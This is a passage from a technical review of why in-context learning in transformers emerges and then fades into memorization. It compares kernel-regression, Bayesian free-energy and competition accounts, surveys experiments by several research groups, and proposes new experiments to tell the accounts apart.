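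An extreme case supports this. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with a fixed first layer on just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network began to generalize after about a million sequences and later generalized almost perfectly. It still had not memorized the tasks after about 800 million sequences, although in theory it eventually would. This was a single run with long contexts of 96 examples.

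But the number of tasks limits how closely a list can match a normal distribution. In eight dimensions, a list needs at least 45 tasks to match the distribution's statistics up to the fourth order, and at least 495 to match them up to the eighth. With fewer tasks, some polynomial of half that order is zero at every task, so its square averages zero over the list but not over the normal distribution. A list of 256 tasks must therefore differ from the normal distribution in some statistic of the eighth order or lower.

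The transformer experiment also used only one list size, so it shows that the shape of the list matters but can't show whether its length does. For tasks drawn at random, the number of tasks is still a good guide to whether the solution fades. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found that test loss rose when its model trained on few tasks and fell steadily when it trained on many.

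### Low-order statistics in images and text

Networks also learn simple statistics first in more realistic settings. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed that image classifiers rely at first on the mean and covariance of the pixels and only later on higher-order statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that networks can lose their ability to classify images from simple statistics alone. They trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on artificial ones that matched each class only in its low-order statistics. On CIFAR-10, where many of the artificial images are unrecognizable to people, accuracy on them rose early in training and then fell, often to below chance. On handwritten digits it hardly fell, probably because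 the mean and covariance are enough to produce a recognizable digit.

In another test, Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these images to the class whose statistics they now had. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and a network that recognized the original objects would give less.

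Pythia language models showed a related pattern on random text that matched the training data only in how often single tokens or pairs of tokens occur. Their loss on this text was lowest between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, because by then the largest model predicted later tokens in a sequence better than earlier ones.

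These results support the general order, but the statistics here describe the inputs, while those in Turnbull and Simon's theory describe the hidden tasks. Belrose and colleagues also speculate that more sophisticated features eventually eclipse the early ones, and that larger models keep the early ones better because they have more capacity. The rise and fall therefore fits both competition for capacity and a single function growing more complex.

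### Where the kernel account applies

The theory predicts error as a function of sample size, whereas fading occurs over training steps. The network with a fixed first layer narrows this gap because it was trained on new sequences at every step, so its sample size grew with training time. The transformer experiment is the main evidence that the theory extends to networks that learn their features.

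The timing of memorization in transformers is harder to explain. In kernel regression, the fraction of a component that the model has learned by a given step depends on the component's eigenvalue, not its size. Adding tasks makes the higher-order components smaller, so memorization should do less damage but need not start much later. Raventós and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer and recorded the step at which it came closest to ridge regression. With up to 1,024 tasks, the number of steps needed to reach this point grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. With more tasks, the transformer was still approaching ridge regression when training ended at two million steps, although the trend predicted that it would come closest earlier. Smaller components take longer to do noticeable damage, which could explain some of the delay, but the kernel theory gives no obvious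 reason for a sudden break in the trend.

The calculations also cover only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) studied nonlinear tasks in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* and found that learning in stages depends on the architecture. Their fixed-feature model transforms each input before a linear attention layer. With $d$-dimensional inputs, it needs about $d^k$ examples in context to recover the degree-$k$ part of the target, so it improves in stages as contexts get longer. A model that learns a nonlinear transformation after attention needs only about $d$ examples and can use all the parts at once. In 20 dimensions, the third-degree part would take roughly 8,000 examples in the first model and 20 in the second. These stages depend on context length, so they do not show how either model would change during training.

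The 2023 handwritten-character task is a more serious problem for the theory. In regression, ridge gives less accurate answers than the memorizing predictor on the training tasks, so the network always has more of the target to learn. In the character task, ICL and recall from memory give the same label on every training sequence and differ only on test sequences that never occur in training. ICL therefore cannot be a less accurate version of the solution that replaces it, except perhaps in its confidence. Turnbull and Simon believe that generalizing solutions to ICL tasks are usually contained in the low-degree parts of memorizing ones, but they did not try to prove this beyond regression.

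### Two mechanisms or two descriptions

For a network's outputs, the two accounts are closely related. We can rewrite the mixture of memorizing ($M$) and generalizing ($G$) predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues use as

$$pM+(1-p)G = G+p\,(M-G).$$

The network starts near $G$ and adds more and more of the difference between the two. Turnbull and Simon's account is the same, except that the network adds this difference one component at a time. If all the components grew together, the descriptions would be identical.

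The one-dimensional example shows how to tell them apart. At $y=0.6$, the estimate with the cubic term is 0.69, the same as a mixture with 42% of the weight on memorizing. At $y=0.2$, that mixture gives 0.37, but the cubic estimate is 0.24. Wurgaft and colleagues' close fits show that a uniform mixture approximates their networks well, but the fits predate the staged alternative.

For each training task, Gibson and colleagues check whether the network predicts the task's sequences better than the generalizing predictor does, which could help with this comparison. Scores on many tasks should improve together if the network memorizes through the overall statistics of the task list, whereas some scores should improve well before others if it stores tasks one by one.

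The accounts differ more about what happens inside the network. In kernel regression, the model keeps the degree-three component once it has learned it, and performance on new tasks falls only because of the components the model adds later. Removing those later components would restore generalization. In the two-layer transformer that learned handwritten characters, by contrast, the transplant experiments traced the loss of ICL to a change in the first layer, which a theory of fixed features cannot describe.

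Both accounts could hold for a transformer trained on regression, because it might use circuits to compute the successive components. The kernel results show that a rise and fall can occur in this task without competing circuits, but not whether a transformer that has memorized its tasks still computes the degree-three component or has replaced it.

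## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Every explanation of fading can produce the basic curve, in which a network gets better at new tasks and then worse. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression and the toy loss that Singh and colleagues proposed in 2025 both produce it, but for different reasons. To choose between explanations, we need experiments for which they predict different results.

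### Why fitting the curve is not enough

Suppose the score on an in-context learning (ICL) test follows the formula

$$S(t) = \left(1-e^{-t/a}\right)e^{-t/b},$$

where $t$ is the number of training sequences in millions. With $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, the score peaks at 0.72 after 2.4 million sequences and falls to 0.14 after 20 million.

The network may build an ICL circuit that then slowly breaks down, or the circuit may stay intact while stored associations slowly take over the output. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so a perfect fit favors neither, and more data would only make the estimates of $a$ and $b$ more precise. Removing the stored associations would tell the two apart, because ICL would return at once if its circuit were intact, but not if the circuit had broken down.

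The odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues passes a harder test than this, because its three constants must fit a whole grid of results, but those constants can also compensate for effects that the theory leaves out. Turnbull and Simon point out that they fitted nothing to training curves, which makes their success more impressive, but rival accounts still predict the same rise and fall.

An experiment is more informative when the accounts predict opposite effects or different rates of change. For example, Nguyen and Reddy's race condition predicted that the diversity threshold would rise steeply with context length, while a capacity limit gave no reason to expect a rise.

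A result is also stronger evidence for an explanation if the prediction came first. Singh and colleagues saw fading disappear from their toy loss when neither strategy was better in the end, then looked for training data that would have the same effect on a transformer. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues saw their complexity estimates unexpectedly stop rising, and then suggested that some networks had memorized incompletely. The suggestion may be right, but it needs its own test.

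The best experiments change the supposed cause directly and keep the other possible causes fixed. Gibson and colleagues came close when they slowed the formation of the induction circuit in their Markov-chain task. With few chains, their network at first memorizes crudely, using the overall frequency of each state to guess which training chain produced the sequence. These guesses get worse as the number of chains grows, and the loss of an ideal crude memorizer eventually rises above that of the generalizing predictor. A network that moved to whichever of the two had the lower loss would therefore also show a diversity threshold, without any race between them.

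Slowing the induction circuit separates these explanations because it changes neither predictor's loss. Gibson and colleagues let only a tenth of the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing how the network computed its outputs. They trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. A run counted as generalizing if the second layer ever put more than 45% of its attention on states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. By this measure, the threshold for generalizing roughly doubled.

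They also checked that the change affected only its target. In runs far from the threshold, the change delayed generalizing but not memorizing. In the companion experiment, telling the network which chain it was seeing sped up memorizing but not generalizing. Cutting one gradient tenfold wouldn't necessarily delay the whole circuit tenfold, so the doubling confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't test its size.

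### Seven manipulations

The table lists seven changes an experimenter can make and the predictions each could test. "Weight size" stands for the explanation based on weight decay, and "final loss" for the explanation that the later solution has a lower loss.

| Change | Predictions | Result | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | Weight size: no fading. Final loss: fading. | Fading in the 2023 image runs and in the regression runs of Carroll and colleagues | Final loss |
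| Decay on attention only | Weight size: faster fading. Final loss: little change. | Faster fading with stronger decay in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer | Weight size |
| More width | Limited space: slower fading. Learning speed: faster fading. | Slower fading in the 2023 image runs, but Park and colleagues' wider networks needed more tasks to generalize | Unclear |
| More training tasks | All accounts: later fading. | Later fading, as Wurgaft and colleagues and others found | None |
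| Equal final accuracy | Final loss: ICL stays. Crowding out by stored associations: ICL fades. | ICL stayed when Singh and colleagues put exact copies of the query in the context | Final loss |
| Different task statistics, same number of tasks | One function learned in stages: memorizing starts at a different time. Limited storage: no change. | Turnbull and Simon delayed or prevented memorizing | Learning in stages |
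| Start from the late solution | Lasting pull toward ICL: ICL returns. Early head start only: ICL stays away. | ICL stayed away in the 2025 tests by Singh and colleagues | Learning speed |

The first two results are compatible, because weight decay can speed up fading without being necessary for it. The 2025 network also fits this view, since Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among its training settings.

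Changing the number of tasks is the most common experiment and the least useful for choosing between accounts. A longer list of tasks takes more time and space to store, needs a longer program, leaves a smaller gap in loss and, if drawn at random, looks more like a normal distribution. Each of these effects should delay fading, so only the exact rate at which the delay grows with the number of tasks could distinguish the accounts. That is why Wurgaft and colleagues' prediction that the delay grows faster than linearly was worth testing.

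Networks that started with a finished circuit for context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) did not move toward ICL when trained on ordinary data. This suggests that ordinary data doesn't always pull a network toward ICL, and that ICL comes first because the CIWL circuit hasn't formed yet. But these networks had previously trained only on data that ICL cannot solve, so they may differ from networks that used ICL and then lost it.

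None of the seven changes isolates complexity, which is central to the Bayesian accounts. The free energy formula favors the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, so ICL's survival with exact copies would also support the formula if ICL is simpler than CIWL. But no one seems to have measured the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures complexity, for either solution. Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiments changed the relative complexity of two solutions, but those solutions had equal losses and neither was transient.

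The results also come from different tasks. Turnbull and Simon changed the task statistics in regression, while Singh and colleagues used exact copies in the image task. An explanation that holds in one task could fail in the other. No one appears to have made all seven changes in a single setup.

### Must the general solution always fade?

The free energy formula, the odds formula and the kernel account all imply that a general solution must eventually fade if the number of training tasks is finite, because the memorizing predictor always has at least a slightly lower loss.

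Yet Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression until training stopped at 150,000 steps. These networks might never memorize, or they might just not have done so yet. Under the free energy formula, a network with an LLC gap of 50 would switch to memorizing at about 7.9 million samples if the loss gap is 0.0001, and at about 92 million if it is 0.00001. In a run of 10 million samples, the first network would switch, while the second would seem to generalize permanently.

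In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues look more closely at their four possible reasons why fading stops at high task diversity.

*The network may lack the capacity to memorize.* Memorizing can replace ridge only if the network approximates the memorizing predictor well enough to beat ridge's loss. Any finite network must fail to do this at some number of tasks, so with enough tasks memorizing never replaces ridge. 256 or 362 tasks may already be too many. A list of 362 eight-dimensional tasks contains 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights, so storing the list should not be the obstacle, but comparing a context with every task on it could be.

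Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which Carroll and colleagues take as a sign that capacity may be somewhat involved. But smaller networks may memorize more slowly, which would lower their thresholds in any run of fixed length.

*The runs may be too short.* The error on new tasks reached its minimum later when there were more tasks, as this explanation requires. But with 128 tasks, the minimum came after only a tenth of the run, and even around the threshold it was not close to the end. The networks therefore had plenty of time to start shifting toward memorization, though the later stages of memorizing could still take much longer than the first ones.

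*The network may become less able to learn.* The late fall in the LLC, which affected every network, may be a sign of this. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar fall in a smaller regression transformer, and many of that network's weights shrank to almost nothing at the same time. Such a collapse could make further changes difficult. Near the diversity threshold, the LLC starts to fall at roughly the step where error on new tasks is lowest. A network could then stay at ridge permanently even if it once had the capacity to memorize. So far, the only evidence for this is the rough match in timing.

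*Training may not follow the Bayesian calculation.* Raventós and colleagues called the network's way of answering "non-Bayesian". Carroll and colleagues suggest that the term may apply better to the training process, which fails to move to the solution a posterior would prefer. This may well be true, but this explanation doesn't predict where the threshold should be.

A test of the first two explanations would have to measure how long networks take to memorize the list as diversity increases. If networks only need longer runs, this time should stay finite for every list. If they run out of capacity, it should grow without limit as the list approaches some maximum length.

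### Memorization time near 7,000 chains

In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain task, the curve fitted to this time goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains, with an exponent of about 2. The fit used median times over four random seeds.

The next table compares this law, minus its linear term, with a made-up exponential law that has no upper limit and matches the fitted law at 1,000 and 4,000 chains. Times are multiples of the time at 1,000 chains.

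| Training chains | Law with a limit at 7,000 | Exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 10 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 15 |
| 8,000 | Never | 25 |

The two laws are hard to tell apart at low diversity but differ greatly from 6,000 chains upward. If a model trained on 8,000 chains memorized after 25 times the wait at 1,000 chains, that would refute the limit. If it failed to memorize in that time, that would rule out this exponential law. But no single run can show that a model would never memorize, because a steeper law without a limit could also explain the failure.

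Gibson and colleagues also estimated the limit by counting the chains on which a network had a lower loss than the generalizing predictor. A network can beat this predictor slightly on some chains by chance, so they first tested three networks trained on endless new chains. The difference in loss typically varied by about 0.001. They therefore counted a chain as memorized only if the network beat the predictor by more than that.

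Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only some of them. Gibson and colleagues estimated the share each network would eventually memorize by fitting an S-shaped curve to its progress and reading off where the curve would level out. This share fell steadily as the number of chains grew, and a straight line through the results reached zero at about 5,000 chains.

They regard the two estimates as consistent, and both do suggest a limit of several thousand chains. But the estimates conflict between 5,000 and 7,000 chains, where the first implies that the network eventually memorizes and the second implies that it memorizes no chain at all. Both are also extrapolated from the same type of network. Gibson and colleagues call the limit a hypothesis and note that a network above it might still switch if it trained for long enough.

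Their simplified model of the memorizing circuit, in which a shallower MLP lowered the limit, summarizes each sequence as a single vector. Giving this vector more entries raised the limit, but adding a layer to the part that creates it made almost no difference. This suggests that the bottleneck is retrieving the stored tables rather than recognizing the chain.

But this experiment also used runs of fixed length. The researchers recorded the largest number of chains at which the simplified network beat the generalizing predictor within 400,000 steps. A deeper MLP might have raised that number by memorizing faster, without changing how much the network could eventually store.

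Weight decay could also cause a limit. Gibson and colleagues trained the full transformer with a weight decay of 0.001, so a network with room for more chains might still not memorize them if doing so lowered the loss too little to keep the extra weights from decaying. Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, so it could not explain their threshold.

On present evidence, the time to memorize grows very steeply, and a limit of several thousand chains is plausible for this transformer. The perturbation experiments concerned the lower threshold, at about 94 chains, so they are not evidence for or against this limit. For regression, a hard limit at 362 tasks seems less likely, because the list of tasks is short relative to the network's size. Slow memorization and a loss of plasticity both remain possible explanations.

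### Two explanations that failed

Before settling on coopetition, Singh and colleagues tested two other reasons why ICL might appear in their two-layer network even though CIWL eventually replaces it.

One hypothesis was that ICL is a necessary step toward CIWL. It was rejected because CIWL develops on nearly the same schedule when the network trains on the ordinary data with ICL blocked, by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position.

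The other possibility was that a transformer's random initial weights might happen to include something close to an ICL circuit, which would develop quickly and then fade during training. This resembles the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which says that large networks contain small subnetworks whose initial weights happen to suit the task.

Singh and colleagues found that three of the eight first-layer heads supplied the attention to the previous position. Switching these heads off in versions of the network saved around ICL's peak reduced ICL accuracy to chance. They then retrained the network from the same initial weights with the three heads switched off from the beginning, and ICL still emerged, only slightly later.

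The experiment shows that ICL did not depend on a lucky start in those three heads. The other five could have had a weaker lucky start, but such starts would have to be very common, because networks with different random initial weights all showed the same rise and fall.

If a simple shortage of heads caused fading, ICL should have faded faster in this experiment, because having only five first-layer heads available should have increased competition for them. Instead, it faded a little more slowly. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because it comes from one run and losing three heads may also have slowed CIWL.

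### Three experiments still to do

The following experiments would use networks small enough for most research groups to train. No one appears to have published them.

**Switching weight decay at the peak.** In most experiments, weight decay is present from the start, so it can affect how ICL forms as well as how it fades. To separate these effects, researchers could train the 12-layer image network without decay until ICL peaks, and then make several copies. One copy would continue without decay, one would get decay on all its weights, and one would get decay only on attention. All of them should use AdamW, so that decay shrinks every weight at the same relative rate. The accounts make different predictions:

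- If weight size matters and ICL needs smaller weights overall, decay on the whole network should preserve ICL and decay on attention should make it fade faster.
- If only the final loss matters, weak decay should make little difference, and ICL should fade in all three copies.
- If the switch is a late bias of the kind that Lyu and colleagues described, its timing should depend on the strength of the decay. Doubling the decay should halve the wait.
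- In the free energy formula, a preference for small weights affects only the smaller terms, so it should have little effect on the switch when there is plenty of data.

The reverse experiment would suit Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer, in which ICL fades because of decay on attention. Their minimal model predicts that switching off the decay at the peak would stop the fading, because the attention term would then grow instead of shrinking. If ICL still faded, the model would be missing a cause.

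**Starting with a memorizing network above the limit.** The easiest way to test whether a network has room for a solution is to start it with that solution. Gibson and colleagues help a network memorize by giving its second MLP layer a vector that identifies the current chain. Researchers could train a network on 8,000 chains with this help, gradually shrink the vector to zero, and then continue with ordinary training. Weight decay should be off so that it cannot push the network away from memorizing.

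If capacity sets the limit, the network should lose its advantage over the generalizing predictor once the help is gone and go back to generalizing. If memorizing is merely slow, the network should keep memorizing and have a lower loss than the generalizing predictor. The free energy formula also predicts that the network would keep memorizing, provided $n$ is already large enough to favor the memorizing solution.

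A network that kept memorizing would prove that the solution fits, but one that failed to might only have had trouble identifying chains without help. A second version could test for a loss of plasticity by giving the same help to a new network and to one that had already been generalizing for a long time. If only the new network memorized the chains, the older one must have become less able to learn.

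**Slowing memorization after the peak.** Gibson and colleagues changed learning speeds to see which solution would appear first. The same method could test how long the general solution lasts. Researchers could take a network with 1,000 chains that has just begun to generalize, copy it, and halve the size of every update to the second MLP layer in the copy. They would have to shrink the updates rather than the gradients, because Adam and AdamW largely cancel a constant change in gradient size.

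The losses, the lengths of the programs and the number of training sequences would stay the same. If learning speed determines how long the general solution lasts, it should last longer in the slowed copy, up to twice as long if that layer is the only bottleneck. The free energy formula, with $n$ as the number of training sequences, predicts no change. The odds formula also predicts no change, unless researchers refit its constants to the slowed network. The constants would then be measuring learning speed.
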